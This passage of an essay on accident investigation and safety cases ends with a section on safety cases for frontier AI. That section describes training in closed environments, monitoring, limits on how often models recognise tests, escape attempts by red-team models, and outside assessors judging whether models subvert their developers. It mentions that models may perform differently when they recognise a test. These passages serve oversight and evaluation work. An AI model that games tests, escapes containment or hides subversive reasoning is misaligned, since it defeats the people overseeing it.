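Bloomfield and Rushby cite a study that applied her method of hazard analysis to a learned system for monitoring prescription drugs and to face recognition in criminal justice, and found previously unrecognised hazards in both. This is evidence that the method can find problems, but not that it finds enough of them to prevent accidents.

Most of the accidents above support Leveson's view. Boeing could have simulated a faulty sensor, and the Ariane partners already had the trajectory data. CrowdStrike's staged releases also show that tight coupling can be a choice, because a fault that reaches a few computers first gives people time to react. But these cases don't test Perrow's claim very well. He did not think most accidents were "normal", and he excluded Chernobyl and the *Challenger* space shuttle. Bloomfield and Rushby associate the Ariane 5, 737 MAX and CrowdStrike failures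 with his idea, but investigators could point to one or two decisive assumptions in each. Perrow's argument is strongest for accidents that arise from many small faults with no such assumption behind them, because engineers can't practically make every valve and warning light nearly perfect.

#### Accidents that come from gaps in knowledge

*Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer, 2010) adds the *epistemic accident*, which neither account covers well. Like the "rational accidents" in Downer's later work, it results from a reasonable belief that turned out to be false.

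In April 1988 an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 lost about 18 feet of its upper fuselage at 24,000 feet, and a flight attendant died. The aircraft's designers had relied on straps in the metal skin to stop a tear from spreading beyond a small area. Boeing had tested this by cutting into a pressurised fuselage with 15-inch blades, and the straps stopped the tears from spreading. It had also pressurised half a fuselage 150,000 times, twice the number it expected in service, without producing a major crack.

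Boeing's test fuselage was new, properly bonded and dry, whereas the Aloha aircraft was 19 years old and had poorly bonded panels that let in salty Hawaiian air. Tiny cracks formed along a row of its rivets and suddenly joined into one that was too long for the straps to stop. Engineers had believed that fatigue cracks grew slowly enough for inspectors to find them.

An epistemic accident is likely to happen again if nobody finds the cause, because other copies of the design depend on the same false belief. Investigators can also learn more from it than from a freak combination of faults. After Aloha, engineers revised their understanding of fatigue and paid more attention to how cracks grow in damaged structures. According to Downer, no similar accident had occurred by 2010.

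Downer expects epistemic accidents to be more common in innovative designs. By that reasoning, engineers should expect more of them from learned models than from conventional software. They may also find these accidents harder to learn from. An investigator can examine a cracked panel and explain why it broke, but may be able to show only that a model misread an image, not which others it would misread.

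Epistemic accidents are often hard to tell from careless ones. Downer points out that warnings that seem obvious afterwards may have looked like the ordinary untidiness of a working system. This is a fair caution about the Aloha cracks, but a weaker defence of the Ariane project, whose partners had the relevant data and agreed to leave it out. A useful test is whether a reasonable engineer could have found the mistake with the information available at the time.

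### What investigators can't learn from accidents

Accident reports don't give a failure rate, because investigators study the failures and seldom count the occasions when nothing went wrong. Even with a good count of miles or flights, a single accident gives only a very rough estimate of the rate. Cruise's cars had driven about five million miles without a driver. One such accident in that distance is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a rate anywhere from one in 0.9 million miles to one in nearly 200 million. In its recall notice, Cruise estimated that a similar collision might happen once in every 10 million to 100 million miles.

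The reports also vary in independence and completeness. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that nobody officially investigated the Therac-25 accidents, so some facts about how AECL developed the software are unavailable. CrowdStrike investigated itself, and Cruise paid for the main public account of its accident. Cruise later admitted giving federal regulators a false report that left out the dragging. Few investigations examine the written safety case as closely as the inquiry into the loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft did.

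The most important gap in accident reports is arguments that were just as weak but never led to an accident. If AECL had never built the Therac-25, the Therac-20 might have gone out of service with its software error undiscovered and its safety record intact. Ariane 4 flew successfully with the unprotected conversion. Boeing told the NTSB that it used the same assumptions about pilots when assessing flight controls on all its models. Two crashes exposed the weakness of those assumptions on one model, but the lack of similar crashes on the others doesn't show that the assumptions are sound there.

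## Combining the evidence for a system of systems

A weak safety argument is easier to find when it is written down. Engineers write down their safety arguments in assurance cases. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins trace this practice to the nuclear industry of the 1950s. Most of the theory dates from the 1990s, when researchers at the University of York and the consultancy Adelard drew on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's work on informal argument.

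Adelard's Claims, Arguments, Evidence notation is named after the three parts of a case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI. Engineers divide a large claim into *subclaims* until each is small enough to support with evidence.

### A port with three owners

Suppose a port wants to show that its new quay is safe. A crane moves containers between ships and driverless vehicles, which wait in a lane beneath it. The port bought the crane's controller ready-made. A vision company runs a camera system that uses machine learning to detect people in the lane, and a haulage firm owns the vehicles.

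Workers enter the lane to release the locks that hold containers in place. If they use a gate, a switch cuts the power to the crane's hoist and signals the vehicles to stop. If they get in some other way, the camera has to detect them and signal the crane and the vehicles.

The port can't honestly claim that nobody will ever be hurt. Its top claim is that the crane and vehicles will seriously injure someone in the lane no more than once in 100 years, or 0.01 times a year. It expects people to be in the lane at a dangerous moment 20 times a year, and 18 of those times they will have used a gate. Four subclaims limit how often the protection fails:

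| Failure | Entries a year | Chance per entry, at most | Injuries a year, at most | Evidence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| The gate switch doesn't work | 18 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0018 | Monthly checks and failure records for this type of switch |
| The camera misses the person | 2 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.0020 | 4,602 staged entries without a miss |
| The crane controller ignores the camera | 2 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.0020 | 4,602 stop commands on a test rig |
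| A vehicle doesn't stop when told to | 20 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0020 | About 46,000 stops in service without a failure |

The total is 0.0078 injuries a year, or about one every 128 years. Adding the rows gives an upper limit even if several parts fail for the same reason, so the port doesn't have to show that the failures are independent. But the total depends on assumptions, which the port has to state in the case. The figure of 20 entries a year, for example, is a guess based on older quays.

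#### Looking for defeaters

A *defeater* is a reason why the argument might fail even if all the evidence is genuine. A reviewer at the port notices that everyone in the staged entries walked upright, whereas people who release locks crouch. The port stages 300 more entries with crouching workers, and the camera misses three. If one of the two people a year who avoid the gates is crouching, the camera's row becomes:

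(1 × 0.01) + (1 × 0.001) = 0.011 injuries a year

That alone exceeds the limit for the whole quay. Rewording the argument can't lower the risk, so the port builds a fence, which reduces entries away from the gates from 2 to 0.2 a year. The total for all four rows falls to about 0.0053. The port could instead have stopped the crane during all lock work, or asked the vision company to retrain the camera and then repeated the trials. If it had accepted a small remaining doubt, the case should have recorded who accepted it and why.

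### An evidence profile for each part

Bishop and colleagues recommend that a buyer compile an *evidence profile* for each bought-in component. The profile summarises the available test results, analysis of the product and its development, and experience in other applications, and can include assessments by a trusted third party. It also records the component's size, stability and total usage, which engineers can use to calculate the worst-case reliability bound described in the section on service history.

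These are the profiles for the port:

| | Crane controller | Learned camera | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 4,602 stop commands on a rig | 4,602 upright entries, 300 crouching | Trial runs on the quay |
| Analysis | Independent assessment against IEC 61508 | Records of the training data, but no readable design | A summary of the haulage firm's own case |
| Experience | 12,000 years at other ports | Six months at one port, with an earlier version | About 46,000 stops |
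| Main gap | No other port has connected it to a camera | Conditions missing from the trials | The firm can change the software overnight |

If the crane controller had 60 faults at release and its developers needed three failures to fix each one, 12,000 years of use support a mean time to failure of at least 181 years. None of that use tested how the controller responds to a camera, so the port also needs the rig tests. Bishop and colleagues advise buyers to include the cost of such extra evidence when deciding whether to use SOUP.

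A buyer can sometimes get enough evidence without looking inside a component, but Bishop and colleagues say that source code analysis may be essential at the higher integrity levels. A buyer can reuse a profile, so a port that standardises on one controller doesn't have to start again for each crane.

Laying out the evidence in this way can also show where it is thin. The case for DUST-EXPERT, the program that advises on explosive dusts, had six safety claims. The claim that the program calculated correctly was supported by seven kinds of evidence, including analysis of its specification and two kinds of testing. The security claim depended only on access controls, and the usability claim only on prototyping. The imbalance may be justified, since a wrong calculation was probably the greater danger, but a reviewer can see it at once and ask about it.

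Bishop and colleagues build the case in five stages. Engineers first set the safety requirements without assuming any particular technology, then choose an architecture and decide what evidence it will need. They add the results during implementation, show that the installed system matches the design, and keep the case up to date during operation. Starting early saves money at the port, because adding a fence is much easier during design than after the quay is in use.

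### Claims that belong only to the whole

Each company could write its own part of the port's case. In a *modular safety case*, each module lists its claims and assumptions, and other modules can refer to them without repeating the evidence. A module resembles an assume–guarantee contract, except that test results or expert judgement can support its claims instead of proof. Habli and colleagues say that researchers developed modular cases to cope with change and the size of modern systems, but that wider adoption remains an open question.

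The port still needs a module of its own, because some claims depend on several companies at once. One is that a vehicle can stop before it reaches a person. The vehicles travel at 5 metres per second and slow by 2 metres per second every second. The camera takes 0.3 seconds to report a person and the port's radio link takes another 0.2, so the stopping distance is:

5 × (0.3 + 0.2) + 5² / (2 × 2) = 2.5 + 6.25 = 8.75 metres

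The camera covers the 10 metres ahead of each vehicle, which leaves 1.25 metres to spare. No supplier could have made this calculation alone, because the vision company knows one of the delays, the port knows the other and the haulage firm knows how the brakes perform.

#### What adding up the modules misses

Critics object that an argument assembled from component claims can overlook dangers that arise from how the components interact. Suppose the camera detects a worker while the crane is lowering a container. The crane stops, as it should, leaving the container in the air, and the vehicle below stops too. But the haulage firm has programmed its vehicles never to wait under a hanging load, so after ten seconds the vehicle drives out from under the container and hits the worker.

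Every component has met its requirements. The vehicle counts as a success in the service record because it stopped when told to. All four rows in the port's table are still correct, but none of them covers this injury.

The usual answer is a hazard analysis of the whole, which somebody has to do before dividing the case into modules. In Leveson's method, the team lists the commands that pass between the systems and asks whether each one could be dangerous in four cases: if it doesn't arrive, if it does arrive, if it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order, and if it ends too soon or lasts too long. If the port has six commands and five typical situations, the team has 120 questions to answer. Asking whether "stop lowering" could be dangerous when it arrives while a vehicle is underneath should lead the team to the hanging container.

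Even this analysis can miss an interaction that doesn't involve a command. For example, the crane's floodlights might come on whenever it lowers a load at night and blind the camera. To find this interaction, the team would also have to ask how each system changes the surroundings of the others.

After the analysis, the port can add claims that cover what it found, such as "no vehicle moves while anyone is in the lane". It still needs to claim that other interactions will cause no more than 0.0047 injuries a year, the part of its limit left over from the four rows. The port has measurements for each row but none for this remainder, so the claim rests on the team's judgement that it has found the interactions that matter.

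### What to reopen when one owner makes a change

Suppose the vision company installs a new version of its model. The new version misses half as many people, but it is larger and takes 0.6 seconds rather than 0.3 to report someone. The company can truthfully call this an improvement, but the extra delay raises the stopping distance on the quay to 10.25 metres, which is longer than the stretch the camera covers.

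The port therefore has to know which claims depend on which component. If the case records those links, it can reopen some claims and leave the others alone:

| Change | Claims to reopen | Claims that can stand |
|---|---|---|
| The vision company retrains the camera | How often it misses people, how fast it reports them, the stopping distance | The gate switch, the crane controller's response to a signal |
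| The crane supplier updates the operator's display | Whether the display can interfere with the stop function, and the rig tests if it can | The camera's miss rate, the vehicles' record of stops |
| The haulage firm changes when its vehicles may move | The vehicles' record of stops, all claims about interaction | The gate switch, the camera's miss rate |

Some of the entries on the right also need support. For example, the port can keep using the vehicles' record as evidence after a change to the crane's display only if it has good reason to think the display doesn't affect the vehicles.

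A buyer often can't repair a fault in a bought-in component. Bishop and colleagues say the buyer may have to work around the fault and justify the workaround in the case. They also expect the case to change when other users report a fault, even if the buyer has changed nothing. DUST-EXPERT's developers planned to update its case whenever a new version of Windows or C++ affected the running program, and to include statistical test results showing that the program was still reliable enough.

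#### Updating the case from operating data

The port can also check its assumptions while the quay is running. It expected 20 dangerous entries a year, or five in the first three months. Suppose it records 14. If the true average were five, a count that high would occur by chance in fewer than one in 1,000 quarters, so the assumption is almost certainly wrong. At the observed rate of 56 entries a year, the four rows would allow about 0.015 injuries a year, or one in 68 years, and the top claim would no longer hold.

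Nobody has been hurt, and the port might have waited decades for an injury to reveal the problem. Lee and colleagues extend this idea to AI systems by linking claims to live measurements, so that the case changes as the system does. This works for quantities somebody has decided to measure. The port would learn about the floodlights only if it also recorded near misses and investigated why they happened.

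### The Nimrod's safety case

In September 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official *Nimrod Review* (2009) concluded that escaping fuel had probably reached a hot air duct. Designers had created the danger over about 20 years by installing the original duct, then adding a cooling pack that used it in flight, and finally fitting permanent equipment for refuelling in the air.

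BAE Systems, the manufacturer, had prepared a safety case for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005. Haddon-Cave considered this the best opportunity to find the flaws. But those involved widely assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and they treated the case as paperwork. The company left about 40 per cent of the hazards open and 30 per cent unclassified. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without reading the reports.

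Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter and easier to understand, having them written in-house instead of by outside contractors, and renaming them "risk cases" to discourage people from starting with the conclusion. His review is strong evidence that a safety case can fail badly even when an independent adviser is supposed to check it. Like other accident reports, it can't show how often that happens.

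### Do assurance cases make systems safer?

Habli and colleagues, who work on safety cases themselves, call the evidence for the value of these cases "poor". The main study they found, from 2017, identified seven claims that supporters make, including that assurance cases are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone and offer a more efficient route to certification. But the study relied on earlier literature and on interviews in which practitioners described their own experience. Habli and colleagues regard published accounts of successful projects as "little more than detailed anecdotes".

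Habli and colleagues want researchers to compare assurance cases with the alternatives, because writing a case uses time and money that engineers could spend on something else, such as following a detailed standard for their industry. Without evidence from such comparisons, they warn, the field risks a "crisis of legitimacy". They don't conclude that assurance cases fail, and most other safety methods have equally little evidence behind them. A fair trial would be very hard to run, since few companies publish their cases and no manager will pay for the same safety work twice.

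Leveson has objected that writing a case encourages *confirmation bias*, in which people look for support for a conclusion they already hold. Habli and colleagues consider this criticism credible. Another common criticism is that engineers write the case only after finishing the design. Habli and colleagues reject this one because good practice is to start much earlier. The Nimrod shows why both points matter, because people who already believed the aircraft was safe wrote its case decades after it was designed.

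#### How many flaws do assessors find?

An independent assessor could correct the authors' bias, but researchers know little about how well assessors do this. They have published lists of common fallacies and detailed review procedures, but have run few controlled experiments. They could, for example, plant known flaws in a case and count how many the assessors find.

The port could roughly estimate how many flaws its case contains by hiring two assessors who work separately. Suppose one finds 12 flaws, the other finds ten, and six are on both lists. The second assessor has found half of the flaws that the first one found, so if that is typical, the ten are half of all the flaws. The case would then have about 20, of which the two assessors together missed four. But this assumes that their findings are independent. If both tend to overlook interactions, just as separate programmers tend to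 make the same mistakes, the true number is higher.

Some researchers have tried to calculate overall confidence in a case from the confidence in each piece of evidence. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed such methods in 2017. They found that supporters usually defended a method with an example in which it gave a plausible answer, but that the methods could also give implausible answers. A figure such as "97 per cent confident" at the top of a case therefore deserves the same scrutiny as the rest of the argument.

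#### Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and Rushby designed Assurance 2.0 partly in response to these criticisms. They want each step of the argument to be strict enough that if the subclaims are true, the claim above them must be true. They also want whoever writes the argument to search for defeaters and record how they dealt with each one. The search can stop when no remaining doubt seems serious enough to change the decision.

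The hanging container shows that the crane, the camera and the vehicles at the port can each be safe while the quay is not. Someone arguing loosely might still conclude from their safety that the quay is safe, but an author using Assurance 2.0 would need another subclaim, that the three systems don't create new dangers together. Stating this subclaim makes the weakest part of the argument visible, but somebody still has to judge whether it is true.

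Assessors using the method also consider how well evidence distinguishes a true claim from a false one. Suppose that 95 per cent of dependable controllers have a certain certificate, but so do 80 per cent of undependable ones. An assessor who thought a controller equally likely to be dependable or undependable would become only 54 per cent confident that it was dependable on seeing the certificate (0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80)). The port's rig tests are stronger evidence, because a controller that fails once in 1,000 commands has only a 1 per cent chance of passing them. If a dependable controller always passes, the same assessor would be about 99 per cent confident after seeing a pass.

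This is a sensible answer to confirmation bias because it requires authors to challenge their own work. However, the support for it comes from logical arguments and worked examples, and there appears to be no controlled trial of whether assessors using it find more flaws. Habli and colleagues also raise the possibility that safety cases help mainly because writing them makes engineers understand their systems better. If so, using software to write the cases could remove that benefit.

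### Safety cases for general-purpose AI

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, proposed that developers of the most capable AI models should write safety cases for their own decisions and for governments. In the same year, researchers at Anthropic published outlines of possible arguments, which they called sketches because a full case could run to hundreds of pages. They thought that a full case should ideally set an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe. In March 2026, Feakins, Habli and Morgan described the debate about such cases as "nascent" in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*.

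Lee and colleagues give three reasons conventional cases don't transfer easily. Developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it, so they can't start from a complete specification. There may be no reliable right answer to compare the model's output with. And a company that builds a product on another firm's model may not control when that model changes. The port has this problem with its camera.

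Lee and colleagues propose a set of reusable templates for claims, arguments and evidence. A claim might be about what a model can't do or the limits within which it operates. If there is no right answer to check against, the developer can argue that the system is no worse than what it replaces. Lee and colleagues apply the templates to a government system that evaluates tenders. If such a system agreed with a human panel on 95 tenders out of 100, the comparison would not show which was right about the other five, or whether both were wrong about some of the 95.

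A template can remind authors to address a question they might have forgotten, such as what happens when a supplier updates the model, but it doesn't supply the evidence. For example, an argument that a model can't carry out a cyberattack depends on tests that draw out everything it can do, and the model may perform differently if it recognises that it is being tested.

#### OpenAI's plan for training

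In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents before any reinforcement learning run on its most capable models could continue. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. Such a case is unusual because it covers how a product is made rather than how it is used, but the Hugging Face attack had shown that models can also do harm during a developer's own tests.

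Under the guidelines, developers try to avoid rewarding bad behaviour, keep the model inside a closed environment, and monitor what it does. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they should also set limits on how often a model recognises tests, pause a run that exceeds those limits, and store records of the model's actions in a form that nobody can alter. The guidelines don't cover how the company or its customers use models after training.

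Several of the procedures resemble parts of an assurance case. The Chinese journalist 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that a colleague who didn't write the case must look for weaknesses in it and write a dissent, to which the training team must reply. This is an organised search for defeaters. Each of the senior leaders who review the case, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, can veto the training run. If somebody finds a new problem that might invalidate the case, such as a security flaw, the company must be ready to pause every affected run.

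Those rules address two of the failures in the Nimrod case by requiring someone to read the argument critically and making a named leader responsible for it. But all these people work for a company that loses time when a run stops. The commentator thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, calls the plan a good list but doubts that completing it all would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He worries about relying on a list of known risks, and would count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. The port has good reason to record near misses as incidents too.

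By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) stated that the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to public release. The company now trains its most capable models without live internet access, and teams of its strongest models try to break out of the closed environment. If they fail, that is evidence that the environment holds, but only against models and methods like those in the test. People must still judge whether all the safeguards together are sufficient, and the company's own safety bodies may review that judgement.

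OpenAI also agreed to let four outside organisations examine its work, in part to complement its safety cases. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, six people from Apollo Research will spend four months inside the company. OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential information from their reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. They will assess four claims:

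- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Demanding tests do not provoke subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- If a model did attempt it, its reasoning would be detectable.

These four claims support one another less than listing them together suggests. The assessors can study training records for the first and run new tests for the second. For the third, they depend largely on what OpenAI's monitors recorded, and those records are reassuring only if the fourth claim is true.
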